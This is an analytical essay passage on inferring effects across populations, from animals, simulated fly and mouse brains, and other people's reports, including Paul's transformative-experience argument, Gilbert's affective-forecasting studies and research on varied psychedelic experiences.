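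To decide when such a calculation is valid, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. The reweighting formula is valid if there is a set of factors, measured before the treatment, such that once we know these factors and the treatment, learning which population somebody belongs to doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. Some differences don't matter. For example, the agent's kind may be more inclined than mice to seek out the drug, but this does no harm because in the experiment somebody else decided which mice got it. Bareinboim (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, provides a test for any such diagram, but the researcher must first draw the diagram from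 knowledge of where the populations may differ.

An agent can also combine surrogates. Pearl and Bareinboim report that experiments on several populations can together yield an estimate that none of them could yield alone. Suppose mice share the agent's digestion and liver but not its visual cortex, while a simulated brain shares the cortex but has no liver. In 60 per cent of the mice, enough of the drug reaches the brain to have an effect. In the simulation, vision goes wrong in 90 per cent of runs with that amount of the drug and in 5 per cent of runs without it. If the drug can affect the agent's vision only by way of the brain, the risk that the agent's vision goes wrong is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.05), or 56 per cent.

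### Differences that nobody has measured

The 26 per cent in the earlier example depends on measuring the right thing. Suppose nobody can measure clearance, so the experimenters instead record a sign of it, whether coffee keeps an animal awake. Of the surrogates that stay awake, 95 per cent clear drugs slowly, so 77 per cent lose their memories when they get the drug. The agent also lies awake after coffee, and concludes that its risk is 77 per cent. But among agents of its kind, lying awake usually has another cause, and only 30 per cent of those that lie awake clear drugs slowly, so the correct figure is 38 per cent.

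In Pearl and Bareinboim's version, the recorded factor is people's language skill, which stands in for their age, and people in one city may acquire the skill younger than people in the other. The experimental data cannot show whether the recorded factor matters or only accompanies the factor that does, because the same figures fit both cases, and the two cases need different formulas.

There may also be differences that no surrogate shows. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, mention natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that worked well in animals and in people. The animal studies missed a severe side effect because it involves a virus that rodents don't have.

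Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it has such a factor. Without the factor, its risk is 26 per cent, as before. With it, the risk could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, since no surrogate had the factor. The overall risk is therefore between 13 and 63 per cent, and testing another million mice won't narrow the range. The agent can still pick a figure within the range, but only by relying on its prior.

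A factor that the agent has correctly identified and measured may still act differently in the agent than in the surrogates. Khosrowi separates three levels at which populations can differ: how common each factor is, how strongly or in which direction it acts, and which causes are connected to which effects. Reweighting corrects only for the first. Codeine relieves pain mainly after the liver has turned some of it into morphine, so people whose livers do this slowly get less relief. If the drug in the example is like codeine in the agent but not in the surrogates, slow processing protects the agent instead of endangering it. Swapping the two risks changes the result of the calculation from 26 per cent to 74.

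### How often animal results hold for people

These examples show how extrapolation can fail, but not how often it does. The largest recent attempt to measure this for animals and people is a review by Ineichen and colleagues, which pooled 122 earlier reviews covering 54 diseases and 367 treatments. Of 281 treatments first tested on animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached human studies, 40 per cent had reached a randomised trial, and 5 per cent had been approved.

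According to *The 5% Problem*, an article that argues for methods without animals, some scientists take the last figure, 5 per cent, as confirmation that animal research is outdated, while others defend animals as indispensable in particular fields. But the figure is not the share of animal results that are true of people, because half the treatments never reached a human study and were counted as failures although nobody found out whether they work.

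Ineichen and colleagues measured agreement more directly for 62 treatments that had at least five animal studies each. Results were positive in 79 per cent of the animal studies, 62 per cent of the human studies and 50 per cent of the randomised trials, which are usually the most rigorous. They summarise the agreement between animal and human studies as 86 per cent, with a margin of error from 80 to 92. This figure is an average ratio between two shares of positive studies, not the chance that a mouse result will hold for a person. Suppose one treatment succeeds in 90 per cent of animal studies and 45 per cent of human ones, and another does the reverse. The ratios are one half and two, which average to one on the logarithmic scale statisticians use for ratios. The agreement would then seem perfect, even though animal results were a poor guide to human results for both treatments.

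The ratio also varies by field. It is 0.99 for diseases of the nervous system but 0.60 for mental disorders, which are closer to Bensinger's hallucinogen example. The 0.60 is based on only seven treatments, and the true value could plausibly be anything from 0.37 to 0.97.

Other reviews report very different rates, partly because they count different things. *Animal to human translation*, a review of such estimates, describes a comparison of six treatments in which the results in animals and people agreed for three. It also describes a follow-up of 101 articles that reported promising results in animals. Sixteen of the treatments in those articles went on to human trials, and 12 had positive results. The success rate is therefore 75 per cent of the treatments tested in people, or 12 per cent of the articles. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* covers treatments for acute injuries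 first tried on small rodents. Of 83 drugs that reached human trials, it counts three as true successes. Regulators had approved another 29 for some other condition, so a drug that fails at its original purpose can still be useful in people.

When a treatment that seemed to work in animals fails in people, the animal result may have been true of animals but not of people, or it may have been false from the start. Suppose 100 treatments seem to work in mice, but 40 of those results are false positives from careless experiments. Even if mice were perfect models of people, those 40 treatments would fail in human trials. Ineichen and colleagues think weak study design explains many of the failures, since many animal studies don't assign animals to treatments at random or hide from the assessors which animals got which treatment. If they are right, the failures are weaker evidence against the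 similarity premise than they seem.

Reweighting could handle some of the real differences. Researchers often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals and then give the treatments to elderly patients with several illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals got the drug about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, compared with 19.4 minutes for people. An experimenter who included old animals and late doses would have results for the groups that matter, but no formula can supply results for groups she left out.

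These figures come from attempts to cure diseases, and a cure has to improve one thing in a damaged body without harming the rest. Bensinger's examples are mostly of damage and disruption, which are easier to cause and probably easier to predict. An agent would therefore be wrong to take 5 per cent, or even 86 per cent, as the probability that an anaesthetic that works on mice will work on it.

### A simulated fly and live flies

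Simulated brains are a newer kind of surrogate, and researchers have tested some of them against living animals. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly using its connectome, a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Their model neurons are simple. When one fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of connections between them. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The strength assigned to each connection is the only number in the model that doesn't come from the map or earlier research, and they did not train the model on the fly's behaviour.

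They first tested the simulated brain on feeding. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, and MN9 is one of the neurons that drive this movement. When they activated the simulated sugar sensors, MN9 fired in every run. When they repeated this with the connection strengths randomly shuffled, it fired in one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real connection strengths.

They then activated each of 106 types of neuron in the simulation and checked whether MN9 fired. In live flies with light-sensitive neurons, they activated the same types with light and watched whether the proboscis moved.

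| | Live flies extended the proboscis | Live flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted extension** | 10 | 1 |
| **Model predicted none** | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But most neurons have nothing to do with feeding, so always guessing "no extension" would have been right about 92 types, or 87 per cent. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 predictions of extension were correct. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent matched the results in live flies, or 84 per cent if this mostly negative screen is left out.

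One of the model's correct predictions was new. Researchers had linked a group of taste neurons, Ir94e, with attraction to weak salt, but the model predicted that activating them would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong. Live flies behaved as predicted, whereas activating their bitter-taste neurons stopped them from feeding even on strong sugar.

The model's mistakes have identifiable causes. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect on the others. In a live fly, a neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps by silencing a second neuron that suppresses the movement, but the model doesn't predict this. The model also leaves out neuropeptides (signalling molecules that can act over long distances), direct electrical contacts between neurons, and internal states such as hunger, so a simulated fly is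 the same whether it has just eaten or is starving.

These omissions limit what an agent can learn from the simulation. It could study what happens when particular neurons fall silent, as they might after an injury. Shiu and colleagues silenced six types of neuron in live flies that the model predicted were necessary for responding to water, and the flies responded less in five cases. But the agent couldn't use the simulation to study the common hallucinogens, because they act on particular serotonin receptors and the model doesn't represent different receptors. The strengths of the model's connections also never change, so it can't learn, and the agent couldn't use it to find out what destroys a memory.

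### A mouse's visual cortex learned from other mice

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a simulation on the opposite principle. They showed videos to mice, recorded how neurons in the visual cortex responded, and trained an artificial neural network to predict the responses. They trained the main part of the network, called the core, on recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core, attached smaller parts to it, and fitted those parts to each of four new mice.

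This resembles the arrangement Bensinger has in mind, in which most of the knowledge comes from others and a short period of observation adapts it to the individual. Wang and colleagues score the predictions on a scale where 1 is the best possible score given the noise in the recordings. Models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse to score above 0.65 for all four, while models that learned from the new mouse alone needed more than 60 minutes. A score of 0.65 corresponds to explaining only about 42 per cent of the variation that a model could explain.

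The simulation also predicted responses to kinds of image it had not been trained on, such as moving stripes and flashing dots. After training on 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to ordinary video, it scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patterns. Models without the shared core needed over an hour of such data to reach that score. Wang and colleagues also measured the stripe angle to which each neuron responded most. For the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preferences, the preferred angles of the simulated and living neurons typically differed by 4 degrees.

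However, the mouse simulation is a worse surrogate than the fly when the change is to the brain rather than to the image. It calculates each neuron's response from the video and the mouse's movements, eye position and pupil size, not from the activity of neighbouring neurons. Deleting one simulated neuron therefore leaves the others unchanged, which would not generally be true in a mouse. Wang and colleagues also recorded only from parts of the visual system, in mice that watched passively with their heads fixed in place. The simulation reproduces how these neurons respond in a healthy, awake mouse, but it doesn't reproduce the mechanisms that produce those responses, which are what a drug or an injury acts on.

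The strongest reason for using a live mouse is that it contains all the machinery, including parts that nobody has discovered. A drug can act on a receptor that the experimenter doesn't know exists. A simulation contains only what its makers put in or what it learned from its training data, so it can't reveal an effect that depends on anything else. But the experimenter can inspect and change every part of a simulation, and the two simulations show that quite sparse models can correctly predict things their makers had not yet tested.

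### An agent built unlike any animal

An agent that is a computer of a new design might have to mark every mechanism in Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams as one that could differ between itself and a mouse. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that nothing then carries over, however good the experiments are. Process tracing doesn't help much either. Researchers knew to examine how the liver processes aflatoxin because they had already seen that species differ there, and nobody has a comparable record of how computers differ from mice.

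When the question is coarse enough, the agent needn't account for every difference between itself and the animal. A mouse and a computer both store memories in the arrangement of physical parts, need energy, and stop working when they get too hot. If an agent running on a computer watches an anvil fall on a mouse, it can reasonably predict that an anvil would destroy its own memories too, because the prediction relies on mechanics, which it shares with the mouse. It can't predict from a drugged mouse what a magnetic field would do to its circuits, because the drug's effect depends on receptors, which the agent doesn't have.

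For finer questions, the agent needs surrogates more like itself, which a machine may be able to get more easily than a person. A person has no spare hippocampus to test, but if a factory made the agent's memory chips in batches, the agent can put another chip from the same batch into the magnetic field and read what remains. Like the test on the agent's liver cells, this tests a component, and two chips from one batch probably resemble each other more closely than any mouse resembles a person.

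An agent that is a program can also run a copy of itself, change the copy's code or delete some of its memories, and see how the copy behaves. The similarity premise is then about as safe as it can be, except for choices that depend on what the agent has seen its copy do. But if the copy runs on different hardware, heat or magnetism may affect it differently, as with the two robots that had different kinds of memory.

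An agent would be worst placed to learn about itself if it were the only one of its kind, had no spare parts and could not copy itself. It could still learn from mice that anvils and fires would destroy it, but it would have much less evidence about how a slight change to its circuits would alter what it perceives.

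## What other people's reports reveal about an experience one has not had

Unlike a mouse, a person who has taken a hallucinogen can say whether she enjoyed it and try to describe what she saw. If a friend is thinking of taking it, her report might help him predict how he will behave on the drug, how he will rate the experience afterwards, and what it will be like. He could get some of these right without the others. For example, he might correctly expect to lie on the floor for an hour and call it one of the best hours of his life, but still have no idea what that hour will feel like.

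The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and that this undermines the usual way of making big decisions. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has evidence that people predict their enjoyment better from a stranger's report than from their own imagination. Both can be right, because a report can help someone predict how they will rate an experience without teaching them what it is like.

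### Paul's argument

In her opening chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it. They love it and would never go back, but they say that a human can't understand what it is like. Paul thinks many real decisions have this structure. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person works out how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, and takes the option with the highest expected value.
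2. In big personal decisions, the value of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like to live through, and people judge this by imagining it.
3. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that only having them teaches a person what they are like. She can't imagine such an outcome accurately, so she can't value it in this way.
4. Some experiences are also personally transformative, meaning that they change what she cares about most. Even if she could imagine the outcome, it would be unclear whether to judge it by her present preferences or her later ones.
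5. So she can't rationally choose an experience of both kinds by imagining the outcomes and comparing them.

*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) gives the rule in the first premise as a formula:

$$V(A)=\sum_{S} p(S)\,U(AS)$$

*V*(*A*) is the value of an act *A*, *p*(*S*) is the probability that the world is in state *S*, and *U*(*AS*) is how good it would be to do *A* in that state. Paul objects that *U* sometimes has no value to put into the formula. In a talk, she describes a tourist in Thailand who can have pineapple for breakfast, which he likes, or durian, which he has never tried. Some people find durian repulsive, and others call it the king of fruits. Until he tastes durian, he can't say which breakfast he would prefer on the basis of taste.

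The tourist can try some, since little depends on it. More depends on the choice when a man who has been deaf from birth, and has built much of his life around the Deaf community, considers a cochlear implant, or when a couple consider having their first child. Paul thinks people can make such choices rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

### Asking people who have done it

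The tourist can ask others. Suppose he values pineapple at 6 out of 10, and learns that 40 per cent of people like him rate their first durian at 9 and the other 60 per cent rate it at 1. The expected value of durian is (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 1), or 4.2, so he should order pineapple. He has filled in *U* without imagining the taste. A common reply to Paul, as Villiger (2024) notes, is that knowing how good an experience would be doesn't require knowing what it is like. If it did, nobody could rationally choose a first kiss or an unfamiliar spice.

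Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, accepts much of this. She agrees that experts can supply the missing values, and may be able to tell us how we are likely to respond and what we are likely to say afterwards. But they don't tell us what the experience is like. An expert could tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour once he can see, and he still wouldn't know what green looks like. Paul thinks this matters because such choices have drawbacks. The man may find his way around less well at first, and his relationships may change. It is hard for him to judge whether sight is worth this if he doesn't know what seeing is like.

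Jenann Ismael, who devised the example of the computer that can't predict its own display, is more optimistic than Paul about imagination. Paul agrees that people can train their imagination, but thinks that novels and films still leave out something crucial. Her example is someone who tells a veteran that they know what fighting in Vietnam was like because they have seen a graphic film about it.

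Paul also objects that population averages don't show how one would change as an individual, as Rushton summarises her point in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*. Suppose a trial finds that a treatment leaves average happiness unchanged. It may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the people two points happier and the other half two points less happy. A wider spread of ratings among the treated might suggest the second, but no trial can directly observe the change in any one person, because nobody both gets the treatment and goes without it. Measuring more traits gives averages for smaller groups, as it did for slow and fast livers, but never a certain figure for one person. The same limit applies to aspirin, which people can still rationally decide to take.

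Paul's best objection is that an experience can change what the people reporting on it want. She says that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem very content afterwards, and that this is no reason to have one. It is doubtful that actual patients seem so content, but her point requires only that some operation makes people content by changing what they want. Likewise, the vampires' enthusiasm shows that vampires like being vampires, which may not matter to someone who is still human.

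Paul and Healy, in *Transformative Treatments*, extend this objection to randomised trials. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but if the treatment changes people radically, the groups differ in kind by the end. Suppose researchers tossed a coin to decide who would have a child, and the parents later rated their lives at 8 out of 10 and the others at 7. The ratings would be the same whether having a child gave the parents more of what they had always wanted or replaced their old wants with new ones that a child satisfies.

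This makes it harder to decide whether to have a child, but not to predict the rating. Whichever explanation is right, the best forecast for someone like the people in the trial is that she would give an 8 as a parent. Bensinger's argument about the hallucinogen is about prediction, so it can hold even if Paul is right about choice.

Elizabeth Harman argues that people can also rely on others' reports when choosing whether to have such an experience. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), she denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine in advance, and argues that a woman who couldn't imagine them could still decide rationally by relying on what others say about their value. Harman considers the worry that parents are unreliable witnesses because they may mistake being glad that their children exist for evidence that their own lives are better.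 This gladness is reasonable even if having children made their lives worse. She still thinks it is generally reasonable to trust people about the value of their own lives.

UNC's *What It's Like to be a Parent* gives the worry some support, reporting that the studies Paul summarises show little evidence that parents are more satisfied with life than adults without children. Parents who say they are glad may still be right, because being glad to have a particular child is different from being satisfied with one's life. A person who asks parents for advice needs to know whether she wants to predict her gladness or her life satisfaction.

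### Speed dates and unflattering labels

*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (2022) connects Paul's argument with psychology by treating the subjective value of an experience as measured happiness. This makes part of the dispute testable, although Paul would object that a transformative choice is about more than happiness. Psychologists have studied how well people predict their own feelings, a task called affective forecasting.

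Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues published two such experiments in *Science* in 2009 as *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*. Bownds (2009) reproduced the abstract and parts of the text on his blog. In the first experiment, women students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it. Some women made this prediction after seeing the man's photograph and a profile he had written, and the others after seeing only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. All the women then received the information they had missed, so they went into their dates knowing the same things.

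National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that seeing another woman's rating of a date with the same man halved the gap between a woman's predicted and actual enjoyment. Yet 75 per cent of the women believed the man's profile and photograph would have predicted their enjoyment of this date better, and 84 per cent believed this for a future date. The study's abstract gives a sample of 25, but the article gives 33 women, probably because it includes those who dated the men first and supplied the ratings.

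In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story, expecting someone to use it to classify them as one of three personality types. Half of them read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each result. Type C was unflattering and included people whose partners usually leave them for someone more suitable. The other half made their predictions knowing only how one previous student had felt about being a type C. The experimenters then classified everyone as type C. Predictions based on the previous student's reaction had 63 per cent less error than those based on the descriptions. A separate group of 63 students, asked which information would be more useful, chose the descriptions by a wide margin.

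These are large gains from one stranger's report, but the samples were small and the events were mild and brief. A photograph and a short profile also give people little information from which to imagine an event. Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette, in *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), that someone else's enjoyment is a better guide than "knowing anything about the experience itself", which is a much broader claim than two experiments can support.

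### When one report is enough

Gilbert and his colleagues wrote that other people's reports are a better guide to an experience than imagination when people react similarly and imagine badly, but a worse one when people react differently and imagine well. The researchers didn't know which case is more common in everyday life.

A simple model makes this condition more exact. Suppose people's ratings of an experience vary independently around an average, with a standard deviation of σ. Someone who copies the average of *n* other people's ratings as her forecast will have a typical error (the root of the mean squared error) of

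$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

The 1 represents her own difference from the average, and the 1/*n* represents the quirks of the people she asked. If σ is 10 points on a scale of 100, the typical error is about 14 points with one report and about 10.5 with ten, and it never falls below 10 however many reports she collects. If her imagination is typically wrong by 20 points, even one stranger's report is a better guide. If it is typically wrong by 12, one report is worse than her imagination but ten are better. If it is typically wrong by only 8, her imagination is a better guide than any number of reports.

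According to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert predicts that if two random people ranked all possible human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. This is a guess, and even if it were true it would be of limited use, because two lists could agree on almost everything, such as preferring a warm bed to frostbite, and still disagree about durian. Gilbert accepts that other people's reports are a poor guide where reactions vary widely. He also says the reports must be recent, because people are bad at remembering how happy they were.

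According to the investigators' grant report on Grantome, Gilbert's group replicated the experiments with a Korean sample and found strangers' reports as useful as friends'. The second result is surprising, because friends usually resemble each other more than strangers do. These are not independent replications, since Gilbert and his co-author Timothy Wilson both contributed to the 2015 papers on these subjects listed in Harvard University's *Scientific Papers & Chapters (by topic)*.

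Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, studied what happens when people have both kinds of information, as they usually do outside a laboratory. They asked people to imagine that a doctor had just diagnosed them with a chronic illness, and to predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read about kidney failure and dialysis. Others learned only that ten people with the unnamed condition had an average happiness of 6.5. Others received both the description and the average.

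Among 591 people, mostly students, those who saw only the description predicted the least happiness, those who saw only the average predicted the most, and the third group fell in between. But even those who saw only the average predicted that they would be less happy than 6.5. Later studies in the same paper varied the number of patients behind the average, and people still adjusted the average. They seemed to think they would differ from the patients, which amounts to doubting the similarity premise.

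Walsh and Ayton treat this doubt as a mistake, but their design can't show that it was. They couldn't give participants kidney disease, so they assumed that other people's experiences are generally good predictors and took the patients' average as the correct answer. Gilbert's experiments are stronger evidence because his participants went on the dates and received the labels.

Researchers also disagree about how badly people imagine their future feelings. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues defend their finding that forecasts are more accurate when people later report their feelings about the event itself, or report them immediately, than when they report their general feelings after a delay. If they are right, other people's reports should help most with questions like the one about kidney disease, which concerned general happiness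 a year later. A person asking how she will feel during the few hours a drug lasts may need them less, if she can imagine those hours at all.

### How much people differ on a hallucinogen

The condition that people differ little is harder to meet for hallucinogens. In *The helioscope effect* (2025), 468 people rated the intensity of a recent psychedelic experience. Their ratings averaged 78.5 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 14.6 and a range of 20 to 100. By the formula above, using one random participant's rating to predict another's would typically give an error of about 21 points. Using the average of all the ratings would reduce the error to about 15. The participants had taken different drugs in different doses, so the spread for a single drug and dose might be smaller.

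People agree more about whether the experience was pleasant. In a survey for *The Afterglow Inventory (AGI)* (2025), fewer than 2 per cent of users described a recent experience as rather unpleasant, though 30 per cent said it had both pleasant and unpleasant elements. People who expect to hate a drug mostly don't take it, so these figures may be too optimistic for somebody who is reluctant. *The phenomenology of psilocybin’s experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which people's experiences differed even though everyone got the same dose of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, relative to body weight. Some had only positive effects, others had anxious or challenging moments, and one person had an entirely difficult experience on one occasion.

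If measured traits predicted these differences, a first-time user could look for reports from people like herself. In the laboratory study, sex, previous use of psilocybin and setting had no significant influence. But the study compared only an EEG laboratory and an fMRI scanner, not settings as different as a laboratory and a festival. *Extended difficulties after psychedelic experiences* (2026) reviews other predictors. One team linked neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, with more intense difficult experiences. Another found no link between neuroticism and the response to psilocybin, perhaps because its studies had excluded some of the people most at risk. Openness and a willingness to surrender to the experience seem to protect people, while taking the drug without preparation, without a guide or in a bad frame of mind makes serious distress more likely.

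In *Baseline Mood and "Relational Triad" Predict Acute Qualities of Psychedelic Experience*, Lipson, Kettner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 654 people who planned to take a psychedelic, both before and after the experience. They used participants' initial mood, social connectedness, mindfulness and spirituality to predict what the experience would be like. This is the right kind of evidence for a first-time user, because she can measure the same things in herself before deciding.

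*Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* (2026) gives the most impressive figure for prediction. In one group of patients, two features of the drug experience, a blissful sense of unity and a fear of losing oneself, together explained about 54 per cent of the variation in how much their symptoms had changed five weeks later. The remaining 46 per cent of the variance corresponds to 68 per cent of the original standard deviation, so knowing both features would shrink the typical error of a forecast by only about a third. Neither feature is known until the patient has taken the drug, so a doctor could use them to forecast the outcome after a session, but a person couldn't use them to decide whether to have one.

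### Behaviour, ratings and what it is like

Reports add the least information about behaviour, because an observer can watch what people do on the drug. They are more useful for things an observer can't easily see, such as whether somebody sitting quietly was frightened.

The best evidence that reports help is for ratings. Gilbert's participants predicted how they would rate an event, then rated it after living through it. None of these studies ran the same test with a hallucinogen, and the wide differences between users suggest that one stranger's rating would be less reliable for a drug than for a speed date. A newcomer would do better to ask many people, preferably ones who took the same drug and dose with similar preparation, and to expect a range of outcomes.

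None of this evidence shows that a person can learn from others what an experience is like. A woman who correctly predicts that she will rate her enjoyment of a date at 70 out of 100 may know nothing else about the date. Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, which Paul also uses, shows more clearly the difference between predicting enjoyment and knowing what an experience is like. Mary has spent her life in a black and white room and has read everything about the science of colour. She could use surveys to predict that she will enjoy seeing red, but she learns what seeing red is like when she leaves the room and sees a red fire engine.

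An unfamiliar experience is rarely new in every respect. Someone who has been afraid, and has watched patterns turn in a kaleidoscope, can partly understand a hallucinogen user who says that the wallpaper moved and frightened her. Reports of feeling that the boundary between oneself and the world has gone are much less helpful to someone who has never felt anything like it. Bensinger's claim that he can infer what a hallucinogen would do to his experience is therefore better supported for fear and moving wallpaper than for wholly unfamiliar feelings.

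A hallucinogen might also change the standards by which a person rates it. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, note that researchers have reported changes in personality and values after psilocybin, but that few placebo-controlled trials have tested this. If such changes are common, a forecast that she will be glad she took the drug could be accurate and still give her little reason to take it. She would learn more if researchers asked people before they took the drug what they would count as a good result, then compared their later lives with both those answers and their later ratings.
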